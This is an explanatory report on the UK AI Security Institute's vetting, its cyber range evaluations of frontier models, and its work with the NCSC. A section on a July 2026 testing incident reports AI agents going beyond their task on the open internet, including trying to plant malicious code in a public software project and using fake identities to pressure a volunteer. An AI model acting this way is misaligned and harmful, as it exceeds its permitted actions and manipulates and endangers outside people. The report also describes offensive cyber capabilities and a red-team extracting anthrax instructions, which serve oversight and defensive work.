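AISI's chemistry and biology team has the strictest vetting rules. In 2025 AISI sought a scientist for the team to define which AI abilities would signal greater danger and to assess developers' safeguards. The post required Developed Vetting (DV), the clearance for TOP SECRET material. AISI is usually open to foreign applicants, but it told applicants for this post that DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals".

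Many of AISI's other researchers need much less vetting. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert sought people to attack the safeguards of frontier models, and its *Expression of Interest - Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* sought people who could build cyber ranges and test unreleased models. Both required only the baseline check that every civil servant must pass. *Research Engineer, AISI*, a general post advertised through the ordinary Civil Service route, required the same check.

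AISI required Security Check (SC) clearance for some posts with wider access or more outside contact. These included the *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, who would protect the institute's cloud platform, and the *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, who would plan that team's projects and represent it to other parts of government. AISI had previously required a lower level of clearance for another security engineering post, the *Principal Platform/Product Security Engineer*.

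| Date | Post | Vetting | UK residence mentioned | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chemistry and biology scientist | DV | None | Largely UK nationals |
| By early 2026 | Principal security engineer | Baseline; CTC eligibility preferred | None | Potentially any |
| March 2026 | Agentic risk researcher | SC eligibility preferred; DV possible | 2 years for SC, about 5 for DV | Potentially any |
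| April 2026 | Research engineer, Civil Service route | Baseline | None | Civil Service rules; no visa sponsorship |
| June 2026 | Director | SC | None | Civil Service rules |
| July 2026 | Security engineer | SC | Normally 5 years | Potentially any |
| August 2026 | Cyber programme manager | SC | Normally 5 years | Potentially any |
| September 2026 | Misuse red team researcher | Baseline; CTC eligibility preferred | None | Potentially any |
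| Late 2026 | Cyber researcher or engineer | Baseline; CTC eligibility preferred | None | Potentially any |

These levels depend on more than how dangerous the work is. The Star describes four members of the red team getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home. Their leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard. A recipe from a model is dangerous but not a state secret, so the people who extract it may not need clearance. The chemistry and biology team has to judge what such answers mean, and to do that it probably needs to see what the government knows about real weapons programmes.

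The stricter rule for security engineers is the best sign of a change over time, because it concerns the same team. The earlier post was more senior and involved protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), yet it required only the baseline. A few months later, a more junior engineering post required SC. The platform may have begun to hold secret material. However, under *National security vetting*, an employer can also require SC for someone who never reads SECRET papers but could do as much damage as someone who does. An engineer with control over a platform used to test unreleased models might fit that description.

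The cyber team's programme manager may also help the team work with the NCSC, which AISI lists among the team's partners. The team's researchers may have only the baseline check, but a manager with SC could hear a classified explanation from the NCSC and turn it into a plan that uncleared colleagues can follow. This is an inference from the two advertisements, which do not describe how the team handles secrets.

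The advertisements give little evidence of a turn towards secret work under Beaumont. The chemistry and biology team required DV in 2025 and again for its virologist post, which closed to applicants in September 2026, after he had left. The red team was recruiting on the baseline check that same month. The two new SC requirements came at the very end of his term. However, so few advertisements could easily miss a change, and staff may hold higher clearances than their posts required when they applied.

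### A researcher newly arrived in the UK

AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas. It adds that not every role requires vetting. Non-technical staff must meet the Civil Service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in the UK.

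A machine-learning researcher from Brazil who moved to London in January 2027 on a visa sponsored by AISI could join the red team with only the baseline check, and might soon be attacking an unreleased model. But AISI has a "strong preference" for people eligible for the counter-terrorist check (CTC), which usually requires two years' residence in the UK. An equally good candidate who had lived in Britain since 2024 would therefore have an advantage.

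It is hard to predict when she could qualify for higher clearance because AISI's figures conflict. For SC, the careers page gives two years or more, which she would reach in 2029, but the advertisements from July and August 2026 give five as the normal figure, which she would reach in 2032. For DV, the agentic risk advertisement suggests around five years and the careers page ten or more, so she might qualify in 2032 or have to wait until 2037.

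Time alone might not get her into the chemistry and biology team, since AISI says DV is largely for UK nationals. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* says that across government, though, "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". But vetting officers look at an applicant's overseas connections, especially in countries with which Britain has difficult relations. A researcher from one of those countries could therefore find SC harder to get than the Brazilian, even after the same number of years.

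An Australian who arrived on the same day could apply for a policy post at once, because Australia is in the Commonwealth, while the Brazilian would first need indefinite leave to remain or to meet one of the other conditions. The Australian would still face the same wait for clearance, so meeting the nationality rule does not by itself give a newcomer access to secrets.

The split would also affect the Brazilian's research. If she found an attack that made a model answer questions about viruses, a colleague with DV might have to judge how serious the answers were, perhaps without being free to explain why. If the government then used her results in a secret assessment, she could not read it or correct a mistake in it. AISI's managers also could not freely move her to a team that needed her skills.

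AISI probably accepts these drawbacks because strict vetting would exclude many of the people it most wants. It pays technical staff up to £145,000 and competes with companies that offer some of them millions. In his review of 2025, Beaumont praised a team "drawn from around the world". Much of AISI's value to GCHQ is expertise that the agency would struggle to recruit under its own rules.

### Secondments

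Secondments would tie AISI to its partners more closely than meetings do. A GCHQ analyst who spent a year in the cyber team could influence its tests every day and would return to GCHQ with detailed knowledge of AISI's methods.

There is no documented secondment to AISI from GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl. The closest case is Beaumont, who came from GCHQ to a temporary post and then returned there. This looks like a loan, but neither his biography nor AISI's farewell describes it as one. The distinction matters because someone on loan still has an employer to go back to. Under the April 2026 research engineer advertisement, the home department of a civil servant joining AISI on loan would help set the terms, including their grade on return. If GCHQ had a similar agreement with Beaumont, his future career depended partly on GCHQ while he led AISI.

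AISI accepts secondees. The same advertisement allowed loans from other departments and secondments from some public bodies, so a Dstl scientist could presumably have applied. People can also move in the other direction. In August 2026, AISI's *Expression of Interest* for specialists in controlling AI agents said that applicants might be offered a role at an unnamed "related government team".

Former intelligence staff work at AISI, but they may have resigned from their agencies before joining. Kyle's letter of February 2025 describes collaboration with Dstl but does not mention an exchange of staff. By contrast, Britain and the United States announced in September 2025 that AISI and its American counterpart would exchange "talent". The Taskforce also named the non-profit that sent it two secondees in 2023. The government may not want to publicise moves by intelligence officers, or there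 may have been very few. A minister could largely settle the question by telling Parliament how many people each body has lent to AISI, without naming them.

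## Cyber testing and the NCSC's threat warnings

AISI consulted the NCSC when building its newest cyber ranges, and the NCSC uses the results when it advises British organisations. This is the best-documented exchange between AISI and any of its security partners, and it shows that the NCSC can influence AISI's work without lending it staff. AISI tests what a model can do under controlled conditions, while the NCSC judges who is likely to attack British organisations and how.

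### How AISI measures cyber ability

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and has repeatedly had to make the tests harder. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to single tasks, and then built simulated networks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In a typical single task, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Marking is simple because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI rates each task's difficulty by how much experience a person would typically need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the make-up of the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time.

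| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, but little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each task tests a skill in isolation, but a real intruder may have to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The tasks also have known solutions, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system without finding a way in.

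A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. It counts the steps a model completes, so it can measure progress even when the attack fails.

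The Last Ones has no active defenders and few of the defensive tools a well-protected company would use. A model is also not penalised for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack can score as well as a stealthy one.

AISI's third measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

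For these figures, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its single tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. This makes older and newer models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do, because they benefit most from longer attempts. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so estimates for long tasks are uncertain.

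### Claude Mythos Preview and the first solved ranges

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth in task length from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

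Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts can understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, an attacker making five attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders, which AISI's range could not test.

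Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-style parts of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

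The single tasks were nearly too easy for both models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even within the token limit, so AISI could no longer measure its time horizon precisely. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The earlier trend did not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out still gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A different choice of long tasks might have changed the doubling time more.

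Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support the comparison, though the newer version of Mythos Preview did better on the cyber ranges. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about either model's ability, because it also depends on safeguards, who has access and what they want to do.

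### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy. This range imitates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route through it.

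Zero Energy has no planned route, so a model that gets through it has found weaknesses that nobody meant to leave there. This is much closer to what a real attacker does than completing The Last Ones, where the designers arranged weaknesses in a chain and knew a solution existed.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The table sets their results beside those from the earlier ranges.

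| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
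| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Infrastructure problems ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty with so few runs, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 runs in a row.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The model's median cost was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do such original security research in its ranges before. The range had taken five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

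Zero Energy still has no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Because of a configuration mistake, the models began with wider access to the internal network than AISI had planned, though without any login details. This weakens the result somewhat, because AISI had designed the range to be hard to enter.

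Results from another evaluator, Irregular, suggest that the missing security team matters a great deal. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have improved more at getting into networks than at avoiding detection. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

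AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or longer attempts might improve a model's performance. That is reasonable for the cyber range, but a real network could be harder because people are defending it.

### Open-weight models

Developers lose control of open-weight models once people download them, so defenders have as long to prepare as these models take to catch up with closed ones.

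In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The gap varies from 4 to 7 months mainly because two kinds of test were used. On the single tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on single tasks but did worse on The Last Ones, where it could not match Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier.

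AISI gave less weight to the range results because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. The number of steps a model completes on a range also does not show whether it stalled because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Their safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

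These results do not show that open models will match Mythos Preview or the Astra models within seven months, because all the closed models in the comparison came out before the jump in April. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

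### The testing incident of July 2026

One of AISI's cyber tests affected people outside the institute. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and found that AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. It later published its findings in its *Incident Report*.

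AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

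AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also disabled the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. It had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, a factor that the law firm Pinsent Masons also highlights from AISI's technical report. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even with the right instructions.

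AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

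The incident makes AISI's cyber work look more like a security agency's, in that a mistake can harm outsiders. It also gave AISI evidence of behaviour it had not planned to test, which linked its work on cyber-attacks to its work on loss of control. AISI directed organisations worried about such behaviour to the NCSC's guidance and free Early Warning service.

### How the NCSC assesses threats

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources. It used this approach in the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which examines how attackers use AI now and projects the threat to 2028.

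Suppose AISI finds that a model breaks into a network resembling a hospital's in half its attempts. To judge whether hospitals will suffer more attacks, the NCSC also needs to know three things it cannot learn from AISI's test: whether criminals can get the model without its safeguards, whether they already have easier ways in, and how quickly hospital staff would notice an intruder. Intercepted messages might help with the first two, and reports from past victims with the third.

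An NCSC assessment is harder for outsiders to check than an AISI test. Another laboratory with access to the same model and cyber range could repeat the test, but readers of the assessment cannot see the intelligence behind it. They have to judge it by the NCSC's record and by whether the assessment's forecasts come true.

The NCSC's forecasts have been fairly consistent about what AI will change. In an earlier assessment, which ran to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to make existing methods of attack more frequent and more damaging, without creating new kinds. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's 2026 annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them work on a larger scale.

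The warnings became more urgent in the autumn. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne argued that AI could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. He noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

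The same month, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The forecast covers roughly the same period as the assessment to 2028, so it may well rest on the same evidence.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's post, which an incident handler co-wrote, drew on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors, evidence that AISI could not have gained by testing a model.

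### From a test result to public advice

The case of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an AISI result reaches the public as NCSC advice. AISI consulted the NCSC on the new ranges before the test began. Neither body has said what the NCSC contributed. It may have described how real attackers work, or only checked that the ranges' defences were realistic.

AISI published its results on 1 December. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, appeared the same day. AISI almost certainly shared its results with the NCSC in advance, though this is an inference from how quickly the NCSC responded.

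The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. It also concluded that open-weight models would probably reach a comparable level during 2027, based on AISI's reporting that these models trail by four to six months. This is the clearest public example of the NCSC using an AISI measurement to make its own forecast.

The NCSC then told organisations to remove internet access from systems that do not need it, and to install security updates for the rest within hours, not days. If they cannot update or monitor an old internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that someone may already have broken in. The NCSC also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

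The NCSC said that none of this advice was new, so AISI's result seems to have changed the advice's urgency more than its content. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, summarised the message as a call for organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. It is unclear whether the target of "hours" came from AISI's test, from real attacks the NCSC had seen, or from both.

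The link had been less direct in April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview. The government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats, and Horne published a companion post. The Record quotes Horne's warning that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security, and then describes AISI's result. The quoted passages do not mention that result, though Horne may have had it in mind.

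The government used AISI's work in its message to businesses. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports AISI's finding as frontier capabilities doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months before. This omits that AISI had measured the length of certain cyber tasks, not capabilities in general, and that its February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Doubling every 4 months means eightfold growth over a year, compared with almost sixfold at 4.7 months.

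AISI and the NCSC also co-wrote a post on how defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. AISI announced the post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Like their joint article on reporting safeguard weaknesses, the post is firm evidence that the two organisations work together.

Other parts of government use the same results. In May, when Britain agreed to share research on AI risks with Australia, the UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, cited AISI's latest cyber findings as evidence of urgency. It also said that AISI's research informs policymaking, but did not name a policy that the cyber findings changed.

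### Where tests and threat assessments disagree

AISI's results make the danger look newer than the NCSC's observations do. In Zero Energy, models did original research and found a way through a network that had no planted route. In real attacks, the NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". These findings are compatible because AISI tests the best models without safeguards, which most criminals cannot get. But an organisation that read only AISI's report might worry about new kinds of attack when its more immediate problem is an old system it has not updated.

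The timing differs too. AISI's results jumped in April, and in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes GCHQ, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Yet nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), or a corresponding rise in exploitation by early November. The NCSC then reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks "since September". The agency may have needed several weeks to collect and confirm reports from victims. Attackers may also have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise without an increase in the total.

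That rise probably did not depend on open models as good as Mythos Preview. In July the best open models AISI had tested only matched closed models from before the April jump, and Kimi K3 was also well behind the leaders. Some attackers may have bought illegal access to stronger closed models. Even so, the NCSC's account suggests that a cheap, persistent model can do damage without being especially capable. AISI's tests of the strongest models may therefore predict next year's attacks better than this year's.

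Zero Energy challenges the NCSC's earlier expectation, in its assessment to 2027, that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. The median cost of $168 suggests that money will not keep others out for long, but it covers only running the model. A criminal would also have to obtain GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and then avoid or outlast a security team, which AISI's range did not have.

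AISI's published tests give less support to the warning about critical infrastructure. Cooling Tower is the only range described here that focuses on industrial systems, and Zero Energy represents a research company's office network. One model's three successes on an undefended range would be weak evidence for a national forecast. The NCSC probably relied more on its knowledge of hostile states and of the poor condition of some British systems.

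Official statements also differ on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In their joint post, AISI and the NCSC described how organisations could keep a "defender advantage" as AI improves. Horne said in April that AI's ability to find flaws could ultimately be good for security. By September David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was arguing that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. These views could all be right if defenders suffer at first but gain in the long run, though the later message is clearly more pessimistic.

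In December the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its recommended standards. It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, and warned against concluding that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. AISI cannot yet confirm or refute the judgement about detection. It said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but in December its hardest range, Zero Energy, still had nobody defending it.

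## The move to the Cabinet Office and joint incident planning

The government moved AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office while AISI was building its harder cyber ranges. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 after Keir Starmer resigned, and on 22 July the government announced the move and the breakup of DSIT. By October, AISI and the NCSC had begun to plan how Britain should respond if AI agents caused a serious incident.

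### Closer to the Prime Minister

DSIT's work went mainly to three departments. The Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and added both words to its name. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. The Cabinet Office took on AISI, AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. It justified breaking up DSIT by arguing that technology is the foundation of industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector.

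Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office teams that serve ministers collectively. It includes a new AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 that became AISI. The new Taskforce drives the government's overall AI strategy, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. Its stated purpose in July was to unlock growth, prosperity and better public services, with no mention of risk.

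The Taskforce is part of the Prime Minister's new office, but the July announcement places AISI only in the wider Cabinet Office. AISI is therefore closer to Burnham than it was in DSIT, though not part of his immediate staff. Jade Leung is both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, which gives the two bodies a personal link. In some ways the move restores an older arrangement, since Ian Hogarth reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary in 2023.

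The Cabinet Office has also long housed the National Security Secretariat, whose officials coordinate security policy across departments. Sharing a department should make it easier for AISI to brief them and hear their concerns. But the institute already had senior contacts there, because a deputy national security adviser had sat on its advisory board since 2023. The July announcement does not give AISI a reporting line to the National Security Adviser.

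AISI's security partners remained under the Foreign and Defence Secretaries. The government's vetting service moved into a new delivery agency in the Cabinet Office "family", so AISI and the service that vets its staff now both come under the Cabinet Office. This is unlikely to shorten the period of residence that vetting usually requires.

The move also separated AISI from the DSIT cyber specialists it had worked with earlier that year. DSIT had been responsible for protecting the government's own computer systems, but that responsibility seems to have gone to DCMS, whose minister Liz Lloyd now speaks for it. Joint work now needs agreement between two departments rather than within one.

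### No new power over developers

The reorganisation did not give AISI a legal right to test models or stop their release. In October Narayan appealed to developers' judgement, telling them, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He also promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", a firmer line than in the summer, when he had only declined to rule it out.

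AISI's access to new models can also depend on the US government. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from using the newest models. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office credited work with the leading developers and the US government. AISI's move closer to the Prime Minister may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did.

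After the move, AISI is still in the same department as people who promote AI, now the Cabinet Office officials responsible for getting civil servants to use it. A bad test result could embarrass those officials if they had already adopted the model being tested.

The Commons science and business committees have continued to follow AISI since the move, but neither exists to scrutinise the Cabinet Office, so it may become less clear which MPs are responsible for scrutinising AISI.

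### Searching the government's own code

Before the reorganisation, AISI and the NCSC helped test whether frontier AI could find weaknesses in government software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes the first of two pilots. GC3, then a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, wanted to know whether models that did well in simulated networks could also find flaws in real code, and whether departments could then fix them.

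GC3 ran hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI to scan public repositories, where developers store their software's source code online. The government publishes much of its new code by default, which helps departments reuse it but also lets attackers read it. Public code was a convenient place to start because departments could share it with AI companies with little extra checking.

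The teams built their own tools, and GC3 describes three approaches:

- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn. They selected possible flaws, checked them, traced their effects and summarised the results, with each agent challenging the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and dealt with false alarms.
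- Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model read the code, looked for ways to combine small flaws into a larger attack, and assessed which of them were real.
- A third department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different staff could repeat the same checks.

The teams produced 407 findings. The most serious included ways to bypass a login, expose data or run an attacker's code. One involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when something happens in a repository. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the automated process would run part of it as a command. The usual protection against unknown contributors did not apply because a comment had started the process. An attacker could have stolen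 access keys and perhaps tampered with the repository.

Participants found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 weaknesses, and they fixed all the critical ones. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place. They concentrated on patching critical and high-risk flaws that an attacker could realistically use.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes the time staff spent building the tools, checking the results and repairing the code. GC3 found that agents flagged possible flaws much faster than people could assess them. GC3 gives no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a team using only conventional tools, so the pilot shows that frontier AI can help but not how much.

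By December, the total had risen to 1,352 findings, according to Chapman (2026) in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*. These came from both pilots, known together as Project Dromos, which covered 548 repositories and 18 departments. If the total includes the original 407, the later pilot added 945. The government again said it had fixed all the critical weaknesses, but has not broken the total down by severity. It has allocated £24 million to extend the programme, with higher-risk systems among the priorities.

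| Body | Its part in the pilots |
|---|---|
| GC3 | Led the first pilot and ran its hackathons |
| NCSC | Co-ran GC3 and supplied specialists |
| AISI | Supplied specialists and research on how well models scan code |
| Participating departments | Built tools, checked findings and repaired code |
| Government Cyber Unit | Led the programme, according to Chapman, and is now extending it |

It is unclear how GC3 and the Government Cyber Unit divided the leadership. AISI contributed earlier research suggesting that many leading models scan code about equally well when given well-designed tasks and tools, and GC3 found the same in practice. The pilot also gave AISI a chance to compare results from artificial tests with the condition of real systems.

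The first pilot required little secrecy because the code was public. GC3 planned to extend the later pilot to closed-source systems. Some of their code may be sensitive enough to restrict which AISI staff can work on it and which companies' models the government can safely use.

### The measures of 12 October

Narayan announced the extension of the pilots in a speech at Imperial College London. He, Lloyd and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would jointly lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Narayan also reported that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster repair matters as much as better detection, because a long list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker who obtained it.

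DCMS, the NCSC and AISI were to jointly develop "robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents in which AI agents cause harm. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, and would require new expertise.

By then there had been several warnings, including models breaking into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests and AISI's own testing incident in July. Neither AISI nor the NCSC had published a response plan by early December. The announcement does not name Dstl or the rest of GCHQ as participants. The work is official and has a clear purpose, but there is no public evidence yet that it has changed what would happen in an emergency.

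The government also wanted to find out how organisations could identify and report near misses, cases in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed, and aviation regulators have collected reports of them for decades. But reporting one may mean admitting to an embarrassing mistake that nobody outside the organisation has noticed.

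Ministers linked this work to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government proposed strengthening the bill and the wider rules to guard against AI-related risks, including loss of control.

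The Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" changes, and to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. Reports of the speech made this sound more settled. Muncaster wrote that there would be amendments to protect organisations from loss of control.

The rules might not cover AISI's July incident, a near miss in which a volunteer refused an agent's malicious code. Neither AISI nor a volunteer software project is obviously an essential service, a data centre or an IT contractor. The rules could exclude some of the most informative near misses unless the government extends them to AI developers and testers.

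Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks similarly argued that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". She also wanted organisations to monitor agents while they run, because some incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal, were being discovered or disclosed only months later. Palo Alto sells monitoring products, but her point is sound, because an organisation that takes three months to notice an incident cannot report it within 24 hours of its start.

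Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells systems for controlling access to software, called on the government to consider kill switches as part of the bill. A company can usually shut down an agent on its own servers, but a switch would be less useful if the agent had already stolen passwords or was running on someone else's machines.

Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. That depends largely on what the government adds to them. In October it committed to extending the pilots, but much of the rest was a promise to investigate.

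### What each body could do in an incident

A hypothetical case shows why AISI and the NCSC might need each other. An AI agent that manages a British company's servers obtains a password for a supplier's network and starts copying files nobody asked for. The supplier sees an intruder but cannot tell whether it is a criminal, a hostile state or a piece of software.

The supplier reports the attack to the NCSC, which can compare it with the methods of known groups, check whether other victims have reported similar attacks, and advise the supplier on removing the intruder. If the NCSC traces the activity to the company's agent, the company can shut it down and change the passwords it had access to.

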